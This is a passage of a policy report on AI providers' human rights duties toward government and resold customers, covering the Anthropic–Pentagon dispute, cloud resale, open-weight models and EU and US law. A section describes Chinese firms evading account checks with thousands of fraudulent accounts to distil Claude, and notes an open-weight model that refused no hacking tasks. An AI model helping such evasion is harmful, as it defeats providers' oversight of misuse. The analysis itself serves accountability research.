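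The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, might be enough to justify the label. All large models are unpredictable, so whether a supplier counts as a risk would then depend on whether the government trusts it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, likewise describes greater uncertainty for contractors.

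Neither case is necessarily over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those run by contractors. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business because it blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

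### OpenAI's contract and the proposed terms

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits through the contract, safeguards that it kept running on a cloud service, and employees with security clearance.

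The published wording was narrower than this summary. The weapons clause applied where law, regulation or the Department's own policy required human control. That policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract fixed the current rules in place, so a later policy change would not loosen the limit. But if current rules allow a particular autonomous weapon, the clause does not clearly forbid the Department from using the model in it.

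After criticism, OpenAI amended the surveillance terms. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes the new terms, which bar the Department from "intentionally" using the systems to carry out surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" at home. The restriction is real, and OpenAI said it covered data bought from brokers, but much still depends on the word "intentionally". An agency that searches foreign messages and finds thousands of Americans' conversations among them could say it had not been looking for those.

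In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion should not count for much. But outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards work on a classified network, and OpenAI may not be free to tell them.

The government also proposed extending the "all lawful" standard to its other AI purchases. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that would require suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose and bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. HSF Kramer said the terms would give the government free rein over the AI tools it buys, and noted in late June that they were still a proposal. If adopted, they would override a supplier's usage policy for government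 customers, including agencies that can arrest people.

### Who should decide?

The argument for the Department's position can be set out as follows:

- Premise 1: Somebody has to decide what soldiers and intelligence officers may do with a model.
- Premise 2: In a democracy, this should be elected leaders acting under laws that courts can enforce.
- Premise 3: A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
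- Conclusion: A supplier should either allow all lawful uses or not sell.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and Amodei himself accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second is also strong, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a model company, who answers to directors and shareholders. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier, whose owner opposed an alliance, forbade any use that would help defend an ally.

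The third premise causes most of the practical difficulty. Someone has to interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance", and in an emergency there may be no time to argue about it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the Department had a reasonable complaint, since no army wants to call a supplier during an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, says that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

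However, a limit agreed in a contract beforehand does not let the developer stop a model while the customer is using it. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. If an officer had ignored the limits, Anthropic could only have disputed it through lawyers afterwards. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot use old versions for ever. This is true, but the Department and its cloud suppliers test each version before they use it, so they can discover unwanted refusals.

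The opposing argument starts from the UN Guiding Principles:

- Premise 1: A company is responsible for its own part in a human rights abuse, over and above what national law requires.
- Premise 2: National law may permit a grave abuse, or may not yet cover what a new technology makes possible.
- Premise 3: A supplier that agrees to every lawful use therefore agrees in advance to take part in some abuses.
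- Conclusion: A supplier should keep limits on the gravest uses, even when the customer is a democratic government.

The first premise comes directly from the Principles, though a government can answer that they are not binding law. The second is well supported. For example, if a country makes it a crime to criticise the president, the state can lawfully search for people who do.

Democracies can go wrong too, partly because a government's own lawyers are often the first to decide what is lawful, and may do so in secret. For years, American telephone companies gave the NSA records of a very large share of domestic calls, under secret court orders from 2006. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on did not authorise the programme. A telephone company that had promised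 to assist with all lawful uses would probably have considered itself safe throughout. The people whose records it handed over could not sue while the programme was secret, because they did not know about it.

The supplier has a weaker case for setting the limits itself. The Principles make a company responsible for its conduct, but its chief executive may still be a poor judge of military necessity. A supplier may also abandon a limit when a large contract is at stake. These problems are a reason for companies to keep to a few limits, publish them in advance and base them on recognised rights, but not a reason to have no limits.

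The two sides agree on more than the insults suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepts that the Department may choose another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to one. They still disagree about whether a company may attach conditions to a sale, and whether the government may do more than refuse to buy if it dislikes those conditions.

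Buyers and sellers in other trades attach conditions, and a buyer can refuse terms it finds unacceptable. The case for democratic control supports the Department's freedom to refuse Anthropic's terms, but not punishing Anthropic through its other customers. A supplier has little freedom to decline a military use if it can lose much of its civilian business for doing so.

### People who cannot vote

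The democratic argument looks much weaker when applied to Unit 8200, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's national elections and so could not remove the government that recorded their calls. Yet under the "all lawful uses" standard, Microsoft should have left the system running, since Israel has an elected government and nobody has shown that its courts would have found storing the calls unlawful.

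The American limits have the same problem. Anthropic refused mass surveillance of *Americans*, and OpenAI's amended contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Neither limit protects a teacher in Jakarta whose messages pass through an American agency's systems. Privacy International argues that companies whose products are used worldwide are treating non-Americans as acceptable collateral, although mass surveillance threatens people of every nationality.

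A supplier can reasonably defend a ban that covers only domestic surveillance on two grounds. Intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign governments and armed groups, so a supplier that banned all foreign surveillance could hardly work with them. American law also gives Americans stronger protection than foreigners, which makes a domestic limit easier to define and defend. The United States has long maintained that its obligations under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights do not extend to people outside its territory, but the UN committee responsible for the treaty rejects that reading.

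Limits on government surveillance should give foreigners at least some protection. An agency can watch a foreign general without recording everyone in his city. Microsoft applies its rule against mass surveillance of civilians in every country and still sells to armed forces. A similar limit for models would let an agency investigate named suspects abroad but not profile a whole population. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover everyone's rights, so a provider cannot meet its responsibility by protecting only its own country's citizens.

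Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons helps foreigners, since American weapons are most likely to hit them. But because Anthropic based the limit on reliability, it may protect them only until the models improve.

### What states should do as buyers

The Guiding Principles place some of this responsibility on states as well as the supplier. Under Principle 4, states should take additional steps to prevent abuse by companies that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from state agencies, including by requiring human rights due diligence where appropriate. This would cover a state-owned developer, or a surveillance company that sells abroad with government export credit. An ordinary contract to buy model access fits better under Principles 5 and 6.

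Under Principle 5 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states should exercise adequate oversight when they contract with companies for services that may affect human rights. A ministry that uses a model to sort asylum files remains responsible for the applicants' rights, even if a contractor runs the system. The contract should state that the contractor must respect human rights too, and the ministry needs people who can check whether it does.

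In the United States, the Pentagon was demanding that suppliers trust its judgment about lawful use while it had few staff to exercise that judgment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) cites a finding by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs in responsible AI.

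Under Principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights by the companies they do business with, including through the terms of their contracts. A government could do this by preferring suppliers that carry out due diligence, or by telling suppliers enough about intended uses to make due diligence possible. The proposed American terms do the opposite, since a supplier that followed its own human rights policy and refused a task could be in breach of contract. A government might reply that its laws already protect human rights, so it doesn't need the supplier's policy. This argument is much more convincing for uses that a court can openly review than for classified ones.

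These principles leave a gap because they mainly treat the state as a buyer that should keep companies from abusing people, whereas Unit 8200 was the customer accused of abuse. A state that wants to spy on a whole population is unlikely to write a contract that prevents it. The state still has obligations under human rights treaties, but in practice the supplier needs to know how much pressure it can apply itself.

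### Leverage over a government

A supplier's leverage depends partly on what it can see and switch off:

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Usually the text of requests, for a limited time | The whole account or one user |
| The Israeli ministry's use of Azure | Billing and other business records; Microsoft chose not to open files | Individual services |
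| Claude on the Department of War's systems | Not the prompts | Nothing after deployment |

A company that sells access to a model normally keeps control over it after the sale, unlike a company that has delivered a weapon, but that control disappears on the Department's systems. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see them. Anthropic could object to a use it heard about from a contractor or a newspaper, but it had no means of finding one itself. Even NSO, despite its failures, could shut down a customer's spyware remotely.

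Under the Guiding Principles, a supplier should at least ask what a customer is doing with its product, but even asking can make a government customer distrust the supplier. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to media reports mentioned in Bot Mutiny, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei assured the Department that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop anything, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust.

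The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes due diligence on government customers harder. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as part of the risk to the Department, and due diligence depends on that ability. A company that wants American military contracts now has a reason to give up control in advance, or to avoid learning anything that might oblige it to use the control it has.

OpenAI may keep somewhat more leverage under its arrangement, because it said it would run the models on a cloud service with its own safeguards instead of handing them over. If those safeguards can block a request, OpenAI has a means of enforcement that Anthropic lacked. But using it would mean blocking requests from a customer that has already punished a supplier it considered disloyal.

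The Department could also turn to Anthropic's rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's announcement soon supported his claim. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider. Replacing Claude therefore took months, as observers had predicted, but not years. The Department did not give up the uses that Anthropic had refused to support.

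Anthropic's limits may have had an indirect effect, because the public argument over them added to the pressure on OpenAI, which strengthened its own surveillance clause within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government can replace one supplier fairly easily, but replacing all the leading ones would be much harder if they insisted on the same limits. However, each supplier can win the contract by being the first to relax those limits.

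A supplier with a clearly better product has more leverage. In April 2026, weeks after the blacklisting, the NSA, which is part of the Department, was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for its hacking abilities. The government evidently wanted a model that nobody else could supply, even from a company it had called a threat. But this advantage lasts only until a rival catches up, and the June export order showed that officials could also cut off Anthropic's sales abroad.

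A provider has the most influence before a government first installs its model, and regains some when the government wants a new version. Once the model runs on a classified network, the provider depends on officials to report abuse, and those officials may be responsible for it. Microsoft could investigate Unit 8200 from its own invoices and emails because the data sat in its commercial cloud. But only people with clearance, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, can examine how a government uses a model on a classified network. If they don't, the provider has little more than the customer's promise to respect the limits in the contract.

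## Can checks work when access is resold or the model can be downloaded?

The company that developed a model often does not handle the customer's requests. Claude on a classified network is an extreme case, but many ordinary businesses also reach a model through a cloud company, a reseller or someone else's product. Others download an open-weight model and need no provider.

### Clouds, gateways and finished products

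When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic is still the seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains Anthropic's own contract, so Anthropic's usage policy applies, and Anthropic may ask the customer to prove who it is and explain how it uses the model. But AWS no longer requires Fable 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic. AWS now keeps Fable requests and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but it shares none of them with Anthropic. For some older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, AWS doesn't keep requests or answers at all.

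Anthropic's terms also apply on Google's cloud, but Google bills customers, sets the usage limits and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to check that customers follow Anthropic's terms.

According to Microsoft, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data itself on Microsoft's cloud, so it can see more there. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards there can send flagged text to Anthropic's safety staff. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude on Microsoft's cloud because of how data was handled there. A provider that insists on seeing more may therefore lose customers who have done nothing wrong.

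| Route | Whose terms apply | Who handles the requests | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's and Amazon's | Amazon | Amazon; Anthropic also has the right under its terms |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic's and Google's | Google | Google; Anthropic also has the right under its terms |
| Claude on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic's and Microsoft's | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
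| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| A gateway or another firm's product | The intermediary's, within limits set by the provider | The intermediary, then the provider or its cloud partner | The intermediary can remove one user; the provider can suspend the intermediary |

Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking Microsoft's code of conduct. But "managed customers", which tend to be large organisations, can apply to modify this monitoring. These could include government agencies, whose use most needs to be monitored.

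A provider can still withdraw a model when access is resold. InfoQ reported that when the US government's order arrived on 12 June, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke every user's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Finding one abusive customer is much harder. Suppose the translation company from the earlier example used Claude on Amazon Bedrock to compile its files on exiled journalists. After a complaint, Anthropic could question the company and suspend it, but would need Amazon's help to examine the requests. If the company had used Opus 4.8, no requests would have been stored.

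Anthropic is now moving some monitoring records into customers' own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, which was planned with more than 100 customers. Automated checks look for signs of serious misuse, such as hacking, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. Any alert goes to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it.

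This makes sense for a bank worried about a thief or a rogue employee. It offers little protection when the organisation itself is the abuser, because the alert goes to the people responsible for the abuse. The examples of misuse also don't include repression. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, but a ministry could hold the only record of what it asked the model.

### Does anyone check the intermediaries?

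Anthropic's commercial terms allow a customer to build products for its own users, but those users must also follow the usage policy. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. It may not resell access without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may suspend access if any user breaks the rules. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* has a similar provision for resellers of advanced models. For them, the terms that normally cover a customer's use of the model apply instead to its "resale and/or supply."

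The restrictions therefore formally apply to the end user, but the commercial terms do not require an intermediary to investigate its users or report on them. Anthropic can ask an intermediary for information, but this is a much weaker check than having an embassy official count vehicles in a depot. Anthropic's published totals do not show whether it has ever suspended an intermediary over an end user's human rights abuse.

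Cloud companies do some checks on customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may look for breaches of a model developer's policies as well as its own. It can email questions to a customer and suspend the account if the customer does not reply. A surveillance contractor would presumably reply, and Amazon would then have to judge whether its answers were true.

The firm that sells the finished product is often in the best position to know who uses it. But BSR found that firms close to the end use may lack the resources and skills to deal with human rights risks. A five-person company that sells document search to police forces knows which forces it serves, but probably has nobody who can assess how they treat protesters. The model's provider may employ people who can, but they cannot assess a force if they don't know it is using the model. It would help if the provider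 asked intermediaries that serve police or intelligence agencies to name those customers, without asking the same of lower-risk businesses such as letting agencies.

### Copying as a test of account checks

The best evidence on how well account checks work against a determined organisation comes from a different kind of abuse, distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic bars customers in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Some of the access came through unauthorised resellers, and some through cloud platforms.

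Anthropic's checks on new customers had evidently failed thousands of times. Its monitoring worked better, allowing it to trace the accounts to the three companies and detect MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. Anthropic then strengthened verification for the types of account the companies had exploited most.

This did not end the problem. In June Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory on such copying, which they traced to late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted.

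Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the advisory accused Moonshot of extracting significant data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June, four months after publicly naming Moonshot. If the allegation is correct, Moonshot regained access while Anthropic was specifically looking for it.

Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the advisory's claims. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the US government is a rival of China, so both have reasons to describe the copying in strong terms. But Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its own checks failed.

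A secret police force could be harder to detect than an AI company that is copying a model, because copying takes a huge number of similar requests, while profiling twelve journalists may take only a few hundred. But most surveillance contractors have far less skill and money than Moonshot, and a company with a reputation to protect may not want to risk false accounts. Checks on new accounts can therefore stop some abusers, but a provider should assume that a well-funded state agency can get past them.

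Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gave a similar assessment of monitoring when she told a US Senate committee that leading American companies had "mixed success" against misuse (Toner, 2026). She said they had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A provider's only quick remedy against a foreign organisation may be to keep closing its accounts.

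### How good are the models anyone can download?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, had earlier found an average gap of four months since January.

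The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested earlier models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

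Even these gaps matter little for much repression, because it does not require the best model available. Hacking a well-defended phone may need such a model, but sorting posts into "critical" and "harmless" does not. The market research firm that began classifying posts by a government's critics could have used a model that was already old.

There is some evidence of such use. The tool for finding calls to protest, which OpenAI described in February 2025, apparently ran on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is a more complicated case. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude, an American model, to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

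Documented cases are probably rare partly because a police force that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has no provider to read its requests or publish a threat report. The developer also can't enforce any safeguards after the download. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The tests did not include profiling dissidents, but a model that helps with hacking is unlikely to be much stricter about profiling.

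### "They will get it elsewhere"

The provider's responsibility, the effect on victims and the burden on the abuser are separate issues. Calling refusal pointless because the customer could download a similar model the same afternoon conflates them.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company answers for its own part in a harm, so a provider remains responsible even if the customer could have used another model. Similarly, a driver who takes armed robbers to a bank is responsible even if they would have found another driver. Whether a provider's help was substantial should depend mainly on what its model did, rather than on how easily the customer could have replaced it. If the model matched thousands of anonymous accounts to real names, the help was substantial, even if a rival's model could have done the same.

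Victims may still be no better off after a refusal, since a journalist goes to prison whether the police identify them with Kimi or Claude. Refusal could even make matters worse, because a weaker model may match an account to the wrong person and the provider loses the chance to see what the customer is doing. That chance would justify keeping the customer briefly if the provider used it to gather evidence or warn someone at risk, but it doesn't justify continuing to sell to a customer that nobody is monitoring.

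Refusal hinders some abusers much more than others. A contractor that only needs to label posts can easily switch models. One that has built a complicated product on a leading model has to rewrite and test it, perhaps with worse results. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of at least fourteen Nvidia H100 chips, and answering questions would take more. A large interior ministry can afford this, but a small contractor may have to rent the computers, and the company that rents them out could also refuse.

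The copying campaigns are evidence that the best closed models are harder to replace than the argument assumes. The campaigns used 24,000 false accounts, and Moonshot and MiniMax apparently put great effort into using Claude even though they already had capable models of their own. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

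But the same campaigns show that the advantage is temporary, since a company that obtains enough of Claude's answers can use them to improve a model that everyone can download. When a task needs the best model, refusing a customer may delay the work by a few months. That could be long enough for a journalist to leave the country, but the delay will not protect people who stay.

### Foreign availability in the arms trade

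Arms exporters have long argued that a refused buyer will go to a competitor. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that controls by one country are generally less effective when foreign sellers widely offer the same item. A company can ask the government to lift a national security control on the grounds that comparable foreign goods make it ineffective, a condition called foreign availability.

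Congress, however, did not treat foreign availability as a reason to lift controls on crime control equipment under the previous export law, because those controls served American human rights policy. A control meant to keep technology from an enemy fails if the enemy can buy it elsewhere, but a control on handcuffs keeps American companies from contributing to torture even if the torturer can buy them elsewhere. A model provider has the same reason to refuse an abusive police force, whatever its competitors do.

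The European rules similarly say that a member state's commercial interests may not affect its duty to refuse a licence over the risk of repression. They also make it harder for one member to profit from another's refusal. A state that denies a licence informs the others, and any state considering essentially the same sale must consult the one that refused. The second state can still approve the sale, but it has to explain why.

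Model providers could adopt this practice. Anthropic already shares technical information about copying with other AI companies and cloud providers, and the September advisory urged companies to do more of this. Providers could use the same channel to warn each other that a contractor had compiled files on journalists. The warning would need to include the evidence, because a mistake could lead every provider to cut off an innocent customer. Each provider should also make its own decision, partly to avoid problems with competition law. Such warnings would not stop anyone from downloading a model for free, a problem that countries don't face when they refuse to sell tanks.

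### What open-weight developers can still do

A developer can forbid abuse in the model's licence, but it usually cannot tell whether anyone obeys. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the downloaded copy. A licence is more useful against a company that has investors who would object to a lawsuit or assets in a country with independent courts.

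Some developers do not impose such limits. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use them for. A surveillance contractor can use one without breaking the licence, though it may still break the law or a cloud company's rules.

Cloud companies can therefore matter more than the developer. Amazon itself sells access to Qwen models that it hosts, and Microsoft processes the prompts for many of the outside models it hosts. These companies hold the customer's account and can refuse service, which makes them possible control points in the OECD's sense. But Amazon appears to apply lighter checks to some open-weight models. It keeps flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this rule. The exemption may be reasonable, because a customer who dislikes the rule can run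 gpt-oss elsewhere, but a human rights check should depend on the customer and the use, regardless of the model.

The developer has the most influence before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. It can assess how police forces and armies might use the model, consult people who document repression, and hold back a version that is unusually good at recognising faces or linking accounts. It could offer that version only through its own API, where it can check customers and cut them off. Many open-weight developers also sell hosting, support or custom versions. These buyers are ordinary customers, and the developer can check them as carefully as any other provider would.

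## Who can make a provider carry out checks, and what remedy do victims have?

Apart from sanctions and export controls, no law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a model provider to find out what its customers do to other people, though a few come close. Courts, complaint bodies and investors can pressure a provider, but usually only after someone has proof of harm.

### The EU's due diligence directive

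The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the closest thing to a binding version of the UN Guiding Principles. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses connected with their business, prevent or end them, run a complaints procedure and report on all this. In February 2026, lawmakers cut it back sharply through *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

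The directive now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from the original thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. A foreign company is covered if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed that figure, and OpenAI and Anthropic will have to comply if their EU sales do too. Mistral, the leading European developer, probably has too few employees to be covered.

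Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must follow them from 26 July 2029. Each country will have a supervisory authority that can demand information, investigate and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion, far more than the provider would lose by closing a surveillance contractor's account.

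However, the authority can enforce only the directive's duties, which concern a company's own operations, its subsidiaries, and business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, that chain covers what suppliers do towards "the production of goods or the provision of services", so it would include a firm that labels a provider's training data. Downstream, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a *product*, and only when a partner does this for the company or on its behalf.

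A customer that uses a model to sort political posts is using a service for its own purposes. It doesn't distribute, transport or store anything for the provider, so its use falls outside the chain, even though the customer may count as a "business partner" because it has a commercial agreement with the provider. A reseller is a closer case because it does distribute something on the provider's behalf, but access to a hosted model is a service, and the downstream half of the chain's definition doesn't mention services. Even if a court treated access as a product, the provider would have to examine how the reseller distributes it, not what the reseller's customers do with it.

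Lawmakers chose this limit knowingly. While they were negotiating the directive, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked them to include technology's effects on people further down the chain (*BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*), but the final text did not do so. According to a Council of the EU document (2024), negotiators also removed every reference to downstream financial activities, so a bank need not check what its borrowers do. The definition also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

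A victim's lawyer could also argue that when a police force sends a model thousands of posts, the provider's own computers match the accounts to names, so the matching is part of the provider's own operations. The directive covers a company's own operations regardless of who is downstream. This is a reasonable reading of the text, which counts people "directly affected by the products, services and operations of the company" among the company's stakeholders. But it would bring the customers of nearly every online service back into a law that deliberately left them out, and a court is unlikely to accept it for an ordinary API account. The argument is stronger if the provider's engineers helped the police build the system.

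Member states may go further than the directive by regulating "specific products, services or situations", but they may not add general due diligence duties that diverge from its core rules. According to the amendment's preamble, a law on due diligence in an entire sector would not fall under this exception. France could therefore probably require checks on sales of account-matching tools to police forces, but it probably could not impose its own general due diligence regime on all AI companies.

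The 2026 amendment also deleted the directive's own rule on when victims can sue. EAPIL's *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal* (2025) explains that this rule made companies liable for intentional or negligent breaches of certain duties, but not for damage caused only by a business partner. It would therefore have done little for someone persecuted by a customer. Whether a company is liable now depends on each country's law, but if it is, the victim must have a right to full compensation.

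### France's duty of vigilance

France's 2017 due diligence law requires French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must cover serious harm arising from the company's own activities and from those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers. If a company doesn't comply within three months of a formal notice, a court can order it to. Victims can claim damages if they show that a proper plan would have prevented the harm.

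The law doesn't mention customers, so claimants have to argue that a company's sales are part of its own activities. In 2022 two Kenyan human rights organisations and the group Data Rights made this argument in a case against Idemia, a French biometrics company that had supplied equipment Kenya's government used to collect fingerprints and photographs for a national identity system. The groups argued that Idemia's plan had neglected the risks to Kenyans, including minorities such as the Nubians, who already struggled to obtain identity papers. The parties settled after mediation, so no court decided whether the duty extends to what a government customer does.

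The case is still encouraging for people harmed by API customers, because a claimant can challenge the plan itself without waiting until somebody has suffered and then proving who was to blame. But the law applies to very few model developers. Mistral is probably too small, and American providers would need an unusually large French subsidiary.

### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act addresses model providers much more directly, but it mainly regulates their models. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give information about the model to companies that build on it. The Act doesn't require those companies to tell the provider whom they serve.

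The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The Act defines these risks to include harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, but the voluntary code of practice that most leading providers use to show compliance concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code includes limiting API access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. A provider could therefore vet customers to comply with the Act, but it would most likely look for people who want to build a weapon. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

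The Act's prohibited practices include social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But the bans apply to AI systems built or used for those purposes, so if a customer builds a social scoring system on a general-purpose model, the obvious offenders are the customer and the agency that uses it. The Commission's guidelines expect providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to forbid those uses in their terms, but a provider can do both without investigating its customers.

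The list also omits many uses that a persecutor might want. For example, no ban clearly covers using a model to read journalists' posts and rank them by hostility to the government. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally doesn't apply when both the customer and the people affected are outside Europe.

Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires a provider to check customers' human rights records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The arrest of twelve journalists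 would fall far below that threshold. An employee who used these protections to report a hacking danger might presumably mention a dangerous customer too. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Americans have long been able to sue companies that regulators leave alone. In June 2026, the Supreme Court largely closed this option to victims of foreign governments.

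The case began in 2011, when followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the American networking company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had done part of the work in California to develop surveillance technology for China's Golden Shield system, and that the Chinese authorities had used the technology to find believers, then detained and tortured them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, the plaintiffs were twelve Chinese nationals and one American. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it did not customise products to facilitate repression.

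The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence about what Cisco knew. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes leaked documents from 2008 in which Cisco treated the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". In a presentation that year, the company said its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. A company that advertises how well it can find a banned group's writings can hardly claim it never considered who would use the results, though this doesn't prove that Cisco's managers knew about torture.

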